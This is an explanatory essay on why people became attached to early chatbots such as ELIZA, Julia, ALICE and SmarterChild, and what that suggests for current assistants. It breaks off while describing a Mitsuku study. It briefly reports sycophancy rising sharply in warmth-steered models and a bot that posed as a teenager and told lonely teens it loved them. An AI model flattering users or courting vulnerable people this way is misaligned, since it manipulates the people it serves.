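# Why Simple Chatbots Drew Strong Attachment, and What That History Predicts for Today's AI Assistants

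## What does it mean to be attached to a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Some users turn to one for comfort, and some grieve when it changes or disappears. Reports of people confiding in chatbots go back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that did little more than rearrange what its users typed. People also confide in the systems of late 2026, which can write software and prove theorems, so it is unclear whether attachment depends on what a chatbot can do or on how it converses. Each stronger model should draw more attachment than the last if capability is the cause. If the cause is conversational style, even a weak program could draw attachment, and a company could raise or lower it by changing a system's style.

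### Attachment and the things people mistake for it

The concept of attachment comes from the study of children. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, proposed that infants monitor whether a protective adult is within reach and seek that adult out when danger, tiredness or separation makes them feel insecure. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist, later distinguished attachment from other affectional bonds. Khan and Blagrove (2026) restate her criteria in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important tie to a particular, irreplaceable figure. The person wants to stay close to that figure and is distressed by involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks comfort from that figure when distressed (a "safe haven") and draws enough security from the figure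 to go off and explore (a "secure base").

The criteria don't require a human partner. Researchers have applied them to pets and have checked them one by one against believers' relationships with God. They disagree about whether any machine meets them. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) cites research in which users of Replika, a companion app, stayed close to it and treated it as both a safe haven and a secure base. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier reviewers who found that no tie between a person and a robot yet qualifies, because most studies asked people about their feelings and did not observe whom they turned to under stress. Other researchers reply that such a strict standard excludes the weaker ties that make up most of what the field studies.

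A less demanding definition of attachment suits the evidence on chatbots. It treats attachment as a bond in which a person seeks comfort from a particular partner and feels distress at losing it. This definition leaves out the secure base, which researchers have rarely tested with machines, and keeps the features that can be observed through interviews, surveys and public reactions.

The word "particular" is hard to apply to software because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, give each user's copy a name and a memory, and move both to a different model overnight. Khan and Blagrove suggest a test: offer a person the original agent with its history, the original without its history, and a duplicate with the copied history. Someone bonded to that one agent should prefer the original to the duplicate, while someone bonded to a character should accept either. Owners of Aibo, Sony's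 robot dog, faced a rough version of this test after Sony withdrew support in 2014, and some paid outside repairers to keep their old dogs running rather than switch to newer models. When a company retires a model that people have been using, it creates a similar test without experimental controls.

Liking a chatbot is different from being attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in a trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks. Among people given the warmer versions, ratings of how engaging the model was fell over the month, while sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose. Psychologists call this a split between "liking" and "wanting". It is the mark of dependence, which is continued or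 growing reliance on a system even when it brings less pleasure or no benefit. Attachment can exist without dependence, as in a good marriage, where the early excitement also fades but the partners go on doing each other good.

Heavy use is also poor evidence of attachment. In the first long-term study of how infants form attachments, babies did not reliably single out the person who did most of their routine care. Many people open a chatbot every day because their job requires it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft judged its Chinese companion Xiaoice mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. A high CPS means that people kept talking, but they might have switched to another program the next day without regret.

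A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure that does not know or care for the person, such as a viewer's affection for a television character. Shu and colleagues treat attachment to AI as a special case in which the bond is still one-sided but the person interacts directly with the AI. Unlike a television character, a chatbot can respond to someone's bad news at any hour, so people can go to it for comfort.

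People can also become attached to a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has, may help a bond form, but attachment doesn't require that mistake. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) quotes an experienced programmer who missed Julia, a robot player in online text games, when it was offline, despite having no illusions about what it was.

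Psychologists also speak of a person's attachment style, which the person brings to relationships in general. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that psychologists usually measure this style in adults as degrees of anxiety and avoidance. An anxious style may make a bond with a chatbot more likely, but it isn't evidence that the person has formed one.

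### Capability and conversational form

Model capability is a system's ability to understand, reason, remember and stay coherent over a long exchange. Conversational form is how it converses, including its turn-taking, questions, warmth, self-disclosure, name and persona. Relationship-seeking is the part of form most directly related to attachment. A system is relationship-seeking when it acts as if it wants a bond, for instance by expressing feelings or interest in the user.

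Warmth and capability are distinct concepts, but they are hard to separate in a working system. Anyone can write one kind sentence into a program, but staying warm and relevant for an hour takes capability. The system has to keep track of what the person has told it, notice when the mood shifts and avoid contradicting itself. Shum, He and Li (2018), writing from Microsoft, argued in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* that a chatbot's emotional skills rest on memory, knowledge and reasoning. ALICE, a chatbot from 1995, won the Loebner Prize for the most human-like program three times, yet programs of its kind could not sustain a long dialogue. Shum and colleagues admitted that the personality of Microsoft's Xiaoice also became inconsistent in long exchanges.

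In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a neural chatbot without a built-in persona gave its age as 16, then as 18 when the user rephrased the question. Xiaoice's reply generator, which received a persona profile as part of its input, consistently answered 18. Age is part of a persona, and so of form, but giving the same age however the user words the question requires capability.

People also mistake how a chatbot talks for what it can do. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants talked with a model that had no memory of earlier sessions, yet they rated its warmer versions about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for seeming to remember them.

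Comparing ELIZA with ChatGPT therefore cannot settle the question by itself, because they differ in both warmth and ability. A better test changes one and holds the other constant. Kirk and colleagues came close by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to a language model's internal activity to make its replies warmer or colder. Within the range used in the trial, scores on most of twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills stayed within 2–5% of the unaltered model's. But sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings tested, a somewhat wider range than the trial's. A person who grew attached to the warm version may have been responding to agreement as much as to warmth.

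### How a chatbot produces a reply

A rule-based chatbot picks or assembles its replies using hand-written patterns. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) describes a program that scans the user's sentence for keywords and applies a template belonging to the most important one. For "It seems that you hate me", the template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program drops the opening, puts "What makes you think I" before "hate", and changes "me" to "you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb. When the program finds no keyword, it prints an all-purpose remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. Julia's method was barely more complicated, according to Foner. Its programmer grouped the many ways of asking a common question and had the program choose more or less at random from a few stock answers.

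A retrieval-based chatbot looks for a reply that already exists. Xiaoice's developers collected pairs of messages and responses, first from social networks and forums and later from Xiaoice's own conversations, and filtered them to suit its persona. When a user writes something, the system retrieves up to 400 candidate replies from this store and ranks them for fit. By May 2018, conversations with Xiaoice alone had supplied more than 30 billion pairs, and 70% of its responses came from its own past conversations. Such replies can sound natural because people originally wrote many of them, but the store has gaps on topics people have seldom discussed. To fill those gaps, Zhou and colleagues added a neural network that composed replies word by word, a much smaller predecessor of today's models.

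A large language model generates each reply anew. Its developers train a neural network on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further on examples and human ratings of good answers, which shape its tone as well as its accuracy. To reply, the network processes the conversation so far and any hidden instructions about its name and manner, and computes a probability for each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers often supply memory of earlier sessions as additional text. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had a second model summarise past conversations and added the summaries to the instructions. A company can therefore change a chatbot's personality by retraining the network or just by editing instructions that users never see.

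The main systems in this history differ in purpose as well as method. A companion chatbot is designed or sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose assistant serves many tasks, and companionship is not its main purpose.

| System | Public from | How it produces replies | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 1966 | Rule-based | Research on typed conversation; its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist |
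| Julia | 1990 | Rule-based | Guide, messenger and gossip in online text games; contestant in tests of passing as human |
| ALICE | 1995 | Rule-based | Open-ended chat, with scripts that others could adapt |
| SmarterChild | 2001 | Rule-based, with look-ups of online information | Chat and quick facts inside instant-messaging services |
| Xiaoice | 2014 | Mostly retrieval, plus a neural network | Companion |
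| Replika | 2017 | Scripts, retrieval and neural networks at first; large language models later | Companion |
| Character.AI | 2022 | Large language model | Conversation and role-play with characters, many of them user-made |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | Large language model | General-purpose assistant |

People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship. A third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed before their trial had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more named general-purpose assistants than dedicated companions (68% versus 5%).

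### How researchers measure a bond

Researchers usually measure attachment to a chatbot with a questionnaire. *Beyond Overlap*, a study of how people relate AI to their sense of self, used a seven-item scale of attachment to AI with statements such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." That item is about AI in general, but attachment is to a particular partner. Khan and Blagrove compare this to asking people how they feel about cats in order to learn how they feel about their own cat. They also found two recent questionnaires, both named "AI Attachment Scale," that divide attachment into different components, so someone who scores high on one may not score high on the other.

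Separation distress, meaning sadness or anxiety when contact with the partner ends, comes closer to the definition. Each week, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Researchers can also study real outages, updates and closures, which Khan and Blagrove prefer to hypothetical ones. But some of the distress people feel when a chatbot stops responding may be irritation at a broken tool, and a study has to be designed to distinguish that irritation from separation distress.

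Self-disclosure, the sharing of personal thoughts and feelings, often accompanies closeness between people. It comes easily with machines, since a user may feel anonymous and expect no judgement. People evidently confide in chatbots without feeling a strong bond with them. In the trial, comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model, including the cold ones, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50.

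Because people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural measure. At the end of the month they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. Politeness could explain some of this, as many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines, but probably not all of it. Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100), and people who had talked with the model for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked with it once. Yet goodbyes were also common among users of the coldest version, which makes it hard to interpret them simply as affection.

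Public posts are the richest source on how users react when a company changes or closes a service, because they record unprompted reactions to a real loss. But affectionate words are weak evidence of attachment. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners give them names and genders and rearrange their homes to suit them, as Khan and Blagrove point out, yet few people would call that attachment. Posts also come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they can show that some users grieved but not how many.

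## What did ELIZA do, and what do we know about the people who confided in it?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s and described it in a January 1966 journal article. The program ran on an IBM 7094, a $2.9 million computer that about 30 people could use at once from typewriter terminals. A user typed a remark and pressed the carriage return twice, and the machine typed its answer on the same typewriter.

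ELIZA generated almost all of its conversation by applying rules from a separate file, called a script. By 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The script that made the program famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Stories about ELIZA are nearly always about ELIZA running DOCTOR.

### From a typed sentence to a reply

The program read the user's words from left to right and looked up each one in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50. The program also swapped the first and second person as it read, so "I" became "you" and "my" became "your".

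Some keywords outranked others. Weizenbaum gives the example "I know everybody laughed at me". If "I" controlled the reply, the program might print "You say you know everybody laughed at you", which is dull. He ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program could then answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" ranked highest. If a user mentioned either, the program would ask whether computers worried her.

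The program also kept only one phrase of what the user typed. If it reached a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it discarded the rest. If it had found no keyword yet, it discarded everything up to that point and kept scanning.

To explain the next step, Weizenbaum used the sentence "I am very unhappy these days". He asked readers to imagine a foreigner who catches only "I am" and, wanting to seem sympathetic, replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The foreigner can attach "How long have you been" to anything that follows "I am", without understanding it. The DOCTOR script printed with the article would have treated the sentence slightly differently:

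1. The scan finds two keywords, "I" and "am". Neither outranks the other, so the earlier one, "I", controls the reply.
2. After the swaps, the sentence reads YOU ARE VERY UNHAPPY THESE DAYS.
3. The program tries the patterns listed under "I" in order. The first requires "want" or "need" straight after "you", and fails. The second requires "you are" and, somewhere later, one of four words for feeling bad. It fits, and divides the sentence into six numbered parts.
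4. The program takes the first reply listed for that pattern, "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE", and adds part 5.

| Part | What the pattern accepts | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any words, or none | (nothing) |
| 2 | YOU | YOU |
| 3 | ARE | ARE |
| 4 | Any words, or none | VERY |
| 5 | SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED or SICK | UNHAPPY |
| 6 | Any words, or none | THESE DAYS |

The result is "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY". ELIZA copies only part 5 into the reply, so "I am not unhappy" would have produced the same response. If the user had written "tired", which is not among the four words, a more general pattern further down the list would have matched. That pattern can produce the foreigner's reply, "HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN VERY TIRED THESE DAYS".

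Each time ELIZA matched a pattern, it used the next reply listed for that pattern. This accounts for much of the apparent tact in the dialogue Weizenbaum published. When the user says she is depressed, the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. When she then says she is unhappy, it responds with a question about whether coming here will help her not to be. These are the first and second replies on the list, though they read like a therapist moving from sympathy to a gentle question. The program's four remarks about her family also appear in the same order as in the script.

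If no keyword turned up, the program usually printed a stock phrase such as "PLEASE GO ON", but occasionally it returned to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the most important keyword in a phrase, the program also stored a reworked copy of that phrase for later. Near the start of the published dialogue, the user types that her boyfriend made her come. At the end she types one word, "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. Weizenbaum wrote only that this happened when "a certain counting mechanism" was in the right state. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, found the mechanism in the program's recovered code. A counter repeatedly runs from 1 to 4, and if the program finds no keyword while the counter is at 4, it prints the oldest stored remark, so the apparent insight about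 bullies and the boyfriend came from timing.

### Why a therapist could know nothing

DOCTOR's manner comes from Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose "client-centred" therapists mostly reflect a client's words back and let the client choose the direction. Weizenbaum picked this role because it is one of the few in which a person can talk sensibly while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. He points out that if someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the speaker assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

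The therapist role also hid the program's failures. "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY" was literally true of ELIZA, but it sounds like care coming from a therapist. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA worked best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, because they then expected to discuss themselves. Psychologists have since studied whether this is enough to explain why people felt understood.

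Weizenbaum wrote that people make allowances for a conversational partner until the allowances become too large and the illusion of understanding breaks down. He judged understanding by whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what was said. For example, a person who hears a man call himself unmarried and later mention his wife will suspect that he is divorced, widowed or confused. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

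### The secretary who asked Weizenbaum to leave

The best-known person to confide in ELIZA is Weizenbaum's secretary. He did not mention her in the 1966 article, where he wrote only that some people had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. She first appears in print a year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). He wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and "of course" knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to talk with it. After he had watched her type a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

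Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history, compare the two versions. In the later one, the secretary has watched him work for "many months" and "therefore surely knew" that it was merely a program. She no longer asks to try it but starts conversing, and after a few exchanges asks him to leave. Weizenbaum also uses the story for a new purpose, to illustrate how quickly and deeply people became "emotionally involved" with the computer. He goes on to say that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

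In a recording played by the radio programme and podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum gives another version of the story. He says he asked the secretary to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to check that everything was working.

In all three versions of the story, Weizenbaum's secretary typed a little and then wanted him to leave. The versions differ on whose idea the conversation was, which matters because waiting eagerly for a turn is different from doing what an employer asks. The 1967 version deserves the most trust because it is the earliest and the least shaped by an argument. But even there, Weizenbaum reports only what he saw before he left, and nobody has published what she typed afterwards.

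She may have made the request because she wanted to discuss something painful or try something silly, or because she disliked having her boss read over her shoulder as the typewriter printed her words. We can safely conclude only that she did not want Weizenbaum to see something she was willing to type to a machine. Calling this "delusional" goes well beyond the evidence, since by his own account she knew what she was talking to.

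Rebecca Roach, a literary scholar at the University of Birmingham, looked for the secretary's side of the story but did not find it. Berry and Ciston compiled lists of the support staff at Project MAC, the MIT programme that housed ELIZA, and discussed whether she might be a composite or even a running joke. They concluded that she did use the program, although their evidence is Weizenbaum's own 1967 passage. In August 2024 they said they believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her. A name would make it easier to look for letters or relatives' memories that might show what she felt.

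The 1976 book contains one other piece of evidence about users. Weizenbaum recalled proposing to save everyone's conversations so that he could examine them, and being accused of wanting to spy on people's intimate thoughts. If he remembered this correctly, the secretary was not alone in treating her exchanges as private. But he didn't say who accused him or how many people did, and people can object to having their private typing read without feeling anything for the machine.

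### The "young lady" and her edited lines

Later writers often confuse the secretary with the woman in the published dialogue, who opens with "Men are all alike". In his 1966 article, Weizenbaum presented the exchange only as a typical conversation with a user, and in 1976 he called the woman a "young lady". Nothing in print identifies her as the secretary. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston that she was, but they have found no document to confirm it.

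We don't know that any one person typed those lines. A printout dated 22 March 1965 in MIT's archives has a similar exchange with different words. When ELIZA asks whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy, the user in the printout answers that perhaps she could learn to get along with her father. In the 1966 article, she answers that she needs some help, "that much seems certain", and she hopes to get along with her mother, who does not appear in the printout. A third version, printed in 1965, has "that much is clear".

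Marino and Berry (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, also found handwritten changes on copies of the famous dialogue, and a second dialogue, "rather pedestrian", that Weizenbaum had submitted with his article. They think he used the transcript to adjust the program until it gave more resonant replies, rather than making the famous dialogue up. Shrager goes further, writing that the conversation was "almost certainly constructed for the paper", or at least rebuilt from a real one and greatly cleaned up. On either view, the dialogue shows what the program could print but is poor evidence of someone confiding in it, since the boyfriend and the frightened father may have come from one real user, several, or none.

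### What the recovered code changes

For half a century researchers had Weizenbaum's description of ELIZA but not the program. Most people who thought they had used ELIZA had used a copy. One version, in Lisp, spread through universities on the early internet, and another, in BASIC, reached home computers in 1977. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of the original code with a DOCTOR script attached.

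In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got ELIZA running again. They typed in about 2,600 lines of code by hand, wrote several missing functions, and ran the program on software that imitates an IBM 7094. In December 2024 it held its first conversation in about 60 years. Given the script from the 1966 article, it reproduced the famous dialogue except in two places, where the replies depend on a feature that this slightly earlier version lacks.

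The test rules out the suspicion that Weizenbaum wrote the machine's lines himself, because his rules do turn those inputs into those replies. It doesn't show who supplied the inputs.

The code also shows how the program actually behaved. The program treated the word "but" as the end of a phrase, a rule the article never mentions, though part of the published dialogue would not work without it. It crashed when a user typed a number, as in "you are 999 today", so anyone who gave their age in digits could have ended the session. Users could also type a plus sign to leave the conversation, rewrite the program's replies, and then resume. Anyone who did this almost certainly knew that the replies came from a list.

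*Inventing ELIZA* (2026), a book by eight researchers including Shrager, Berry and Ciston, brings these findings together. Its main argument, as Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) summarise it, is that ELIZA was a general system for running conversations and DOCTOR only one demonstration of it. The book identifies at least five versions of the program. Other scripts taught mathematics, discussed a poem or parodied President Nixon's way of talking. *ELIZA version variation* (Berry, 2024) reports that later versions could also carry out calculations, store the results and run three scripts at once.

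ELIZA's versions allow a rough comparison of ability and conversational style. All the stories of people confiding involve the therapist version, not the more capable versions that taught physics and mathematics. This suggests that style mattered more than ability, but the evidence is weak. A student working through a physics lesson has no particular reason to mention her father. The code for the later versions is also lost, and little evidence survives of how people used them.

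### Psychiatrists and the first backlash

Weizenbaum expected people to overrate computers. In 1962 he published an article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple game-playing program that gave "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) draws on that article and an unpublished outline to argue that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, and never meant it as a companion or a therapist. In the 1966 article, Weizenbaum wrote that he wanted to rob the program of its "aura of magic".

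Some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a prototype of a clinical tool. In an interview with the historian Pamela McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called them "instant converts" and recalled that many in the Cambridge area urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. Jeff Barnett, a programmer at a California company that ran a copy, remembered that after a *Playboy* article mentioned the program, so many therapists called to offer their expertise that his colleagues prepared a stock letter to put them off.

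The most serious advocate of computer psychotherapy was Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who built computer models of neurosis and paranoia. He had been on good terms with Weizenbaum, who thanked him in print in 1963 for his advice and support. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues published their own proposal for computer psychotherapy. They argued that mental hospitals had too few therapists and that a shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would design and supervise the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. Colby's group did not claim that the program was ready for patients. The proposal rested on a view of the therapist as someone who takes in information and applies rules to decide what to say, work that a computer might share.

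Weizenbaum rejected that view. He argued in 1976 that one person can help another with emotional troubles only by sharing, to some degree, in the other's experience of them, and a program has no experience to draw on. He was appalled that psychiatrists could think a mechanical parody of one interviewing technique had captured something essential about their work. On this argument, a better program would not help, because the mistake was using a machine in that role at all. He also came to see people's readiness to believe in the program as a symptom of a wider problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes his book as diagnosing a pathology of "modern man" in a world conquered by science and technology.

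John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered Weizenbaum in a hostile review. McCarthy wrote that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people, although he doubted that computer science was up to it. His reply changes the question from what a therapist must be to whether patients get better. That is a reasonable test, and Colby's argument about the shortage of therapists depends on it, since a program that reaches hundreds of patients an hour is worth having only if it helps them. But neither side had the clinical evidence to settle the matter. Marino and Berry found signs in Weizenbaum's papers that his position isolated him at MIT, where colleagues treated him as a heretic.

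Clinicians were less united than Weizenbaum's complaints suggest. Gardner Quarton, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, took an interest in ELIZA, and Weizenbaum worked with his group. He remembered them as cautious about using the program in psychiatric settings, and as allies against the enthusiasts. They wanted to use it for research. In an ordinary conversation, both people adjust what they say to each other, which makes either one hard to study, but a program with fixed rules kept one side constant. They also warned that arguments about whether the computer was intelligent could distract from this work. Barnett recalled showing the program to a married couple, both psychology professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who laughed and called it perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

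The dispute was about whether a machine should treat people and whether users misunderstood it. Attachment barely came up, and the critics did not warn that people would be unable to give up the program. Some later laws require that users be told they are talking to a machine, but this would have made no difference to the secretary, who already knew.

### Disclosure without a record of attachment

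The only known transcripts of ordinary people talking with the original ELIZA come from the Massachusetts General research. Shrager and his colleagues found them among the papers of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied such conversations in the late 1960s. The hospital team used its own script, called YapYap. In an extract the team published in 1967, a subject begins by typing that he or she has been very depressed and, when prompted for more, adds that the feelings usually start on going to work. The subject disclosed this quickly, but people taking part in an experiment at a psychiatric laboratory may well have thought they were supposed to say such things.

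Elsewhere people seem to have treated ELIZA mainly as a toy. Bernie Cosell, who wrote the Lisp copy at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, remembered that everyone there played with it. Barnett's team used it to entertain spouses and partners who visited the laboratory at night and got in the way. These are memories recorded decades later, and someone who had confided in the program might not have told a colleague. Still, they suggest that not everyone who tried ELIZA began confiding in it.

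Some people probably told ELIZA private things within minutes, and at least one probably did so, or was about to, while knowing it was a program. This required very little ability from the machine. But the evidence doesn't establish attachment, since people also confide in chatbots without feeling a strong bond. The secretary's story is only a few sentences long, and no surviving account describes a user who came back to ELIZA week after week or turned to it in a bad moment.

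It is also unknown how common confiding in ELIZA was. Weizenbaum never counted his users or ran the experiments he had outlined. In the early 1970s, MIT stopped using the computer system that ran ELIZA, and the original program disappeared with it. No known account describes anyone who missed it, but copies were easy to find by then, and nobody seems to have asked users whether they did.

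## Did other simple chatbots draw attachment?

At least one user, the programmer Linda Julien, is known to have missed Julia, while no user is known to have missed ELIZA. Foner wrote that Julien reacted as people do to the absence of a friend or a pet, not as she would have to a mislaid pair of pliers. The records of Julia and four later chatbots suggest that few users became attached as Julien did, but the records are thin, and the people who kept them often had a product to promote.

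### Julia and the man who courted it

Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University put the chatbot Julia online in January 1990. It ran in TinyMUDs, text-only online worlds where players typed what their characters said and did. Julia logged in like any other player and insisted that it was female when people kept asking. Everyone appeared only as lines of text, so nothing on the screen marked Julia as a program.

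Julia was also useful. It counted 1,605 rooms in the world where Foner first met it, and could give directions between them. It gave small sums of the world's money to players who asked, and at one point it was holding 144 messages for 98 players. As a beginner, Foner relied on it so heavily that he once stayed out of that world because Julia was offline. People who missed Julia may therefore have partly missed having a good guide, though Julien was an experienced player who presumably needed directions less than Foner did.

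The most famous user is a man Mauldin called "Barry", who spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce Julia. Mauldin did not adjust its replies to encourage him. Barry told Julia he was looking for someone to share secrets with, invited it to his room and repeatedly asked how it could answer so fast. When it once replied that it had premenstrual syndrome, he said he would not bother it in that condition, then went on with his questions. On 21 July he decided that Julia was real and, later in the same conversation, that it was fake. The next day he complained to other players that it said the same things every time, and one told him it was all macros, or canned commands.

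Barry came back day after day, but he was pursuing what he thought might be a real woman. In the published part of the log, about half of the total, he doesn't turn to Julia for comfort, and Mauldin was not sure that he ever worked out what Julia was. He is therefore a better example of someone misled by a program than of someone attached to one.

His story has spread much further than Julien's. Mauldin told it to Time, explaining that the man took Julia's refusals for coyness. The sociologist Sherry Turkle retold it in her 1995 book *Life on the Screen*. According to *Entertaining Agents*, a web page about Julia, both Turkle's book and Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck* drew on Foner's paper. Every version describes the same man and goes back to the same log, so the retellings don't show that such courtships were common.

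Foner also interviewed a player called Lara, who had not been told what Julia was and found it dull. Julia talked about little except ice hockey, did not know what the Stanley Cup was, and a few days later asked her again whether she was a hockey fan. Lara took Julia for a person with poor social skills, felt sorry for it, and began to avoid it. Believing that Julia was human had made her like it less. When she worked out that it was a robot, she became keen to talk to it again, mostly to test it. She said she would not try to become real friends with a machine, because it could not become attached to her.

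According to Foner, many players already knew that Julia was a program, and most of those who found out were not particularly distressed. When he introduced a colleague to Julia, about half of the players the colleague met over the next two or three hours warned her that it was a program. Julia had recorded at least 2,688 names in that world, though many of those players may never have spoken to it. The written record describes only a handful of them, and just one who said she missed it.

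Julia moved to the World Wide Web in 1994. Time reported a few years later that about two dozen people a day stumbled across it there. The program no longer served as a guide or belonged to a community where people knew one another. Its following may have shrunk because of poor publicity, but players may also have valued Julia more as part of a community than as a conversation partner.

### Large audiences, few facts about them

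Richard Wallace, ALICE's creator, put the program on the web in November 1995. Visitors asked its name, where it lived and what it looked like, then left after three or four exchanges. Wallace read the logs, found the remarks that ALICE had failed to recognise, and wrote replies to the most common ones. He explains in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* that this worked because people are repetitive. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed. By the early 2000s, ALICE had about 41,000 pairs of patterns and replies, compared with roughly 200 in ELIZA.

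*Approximating Life* (2002), a New York Times profile of Wallace, reports that the average conversation with his chatbot grew to 20 exchanges. Thousands of people visited each day. Some confessed intimate details of their lives while Wallace watched the conversations as they happened, and some talked for hours and returned repeatedly.

ALICE remained a rule-based program with much the same manner, and people stayed longer as it learned to handle more of what they said, which is some evidence that capability mattered. The comparison is loose, because ALICE's audience was changing too and Wallace was also writing funnier lines. He once tried about 40 opening questions to see which led to the longest conversations. "What is your favorite movie?" came first, and a question about the causes of the First World War came last. The movie question may have won because it was friendlier, or because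 ALICE had more to say about films. Wallace lost the original data, though he wrote that anyone could easily repeat the experiment with newer software.

No one asked the people who stayed for hours why they did so. When ALICE asked users their age, about half said they were under 18, Wallace found, but many users deliberately gave it false information. People who did confide in ALICE got little in return. It answered any sentence that began "I need help" with a stock request to put it in the form of a question. Wallace pointed out that this reply worked equally well for help with installing software and help with a marriage.

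SmarterChild had a far larger audience. ActiveBuddy, which began in January 2000 (Hsu, 2025, *SmarterChild*), launched it in the summer of 2001 on the instant-messaging services that teenagers used to talk to their friends. Within a year it had reached 8 million screen names and more than 1 million users a week, according to InternetNews' *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*. Many people did not stay. By those figures, only about one in eight of the screen names that had ever contacted SmarterChild used it in a typical week.

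Accounts of what its users wanted differ depending on who gave them and when. While the service was running, ActiveBuddy's vice president Chris Bray said in WNYC Studios' *Online buddies hawking products* that the company's bots were there to deliver information and services, not to be online friends. He also said that profanity, sex and questions about the bot itself were popular. Users who swore too much had to apologise before the program would talk normally again, and they made a game of tricking it into accepting a false apology.

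Years later, one of SmarterChild's makers gave a more tender account in VentureBeat's *The trouble with bots*. Traffic rose at 3 p.m. Eastern time, when East Coast children got home from school, again when West Coast children did, and again around midnight. The maker's explanation was that the children were lonely. They may have been, but any game popular with schoolchildren would be busy at the same hours. *Early AI chatbot*, a retrospective by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, also describes SmarterChild as having "consoled" a generation of young people, but offers no survey of them to support the claim.

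Bray's account is closer in time, but he had reason to play down friendship because he was answering critics who objected to companies using artificial friends to sell things to children. His interviewer described another bot built with the company's software, for the magazine *ElleGirl*. It posed as a 16-year-old redhead and told lonely teenagers it loved them if they said so first. Bray did not dispute this, and said that there was not enough love in the world anyway and that it was all a game. The bot was crudely relationship-seeking two decades before regulators took an interest in such behaviour, but no one recorded whether any teenager took it seriously.

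### Three weeks with Mitsuku

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, recruited people to talk to a chatbot and asked them about it every time, which the makers of these programs had not done. They chose Mitsuku, later renamed Kuki, which its author had written in the scripting language that Wallace devised for ALICE. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize four times by 2018, once more than ALICE, so if any rule-based program could make friends through conversation alone, it was a strong candidate.

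The 118 participants, mostly students, each had seven conversations with Mitsuku over three weeks. After each one they filled in a questionnaire about the things that help people become friends:

- social attraction, or how much they liked the chatbot as company
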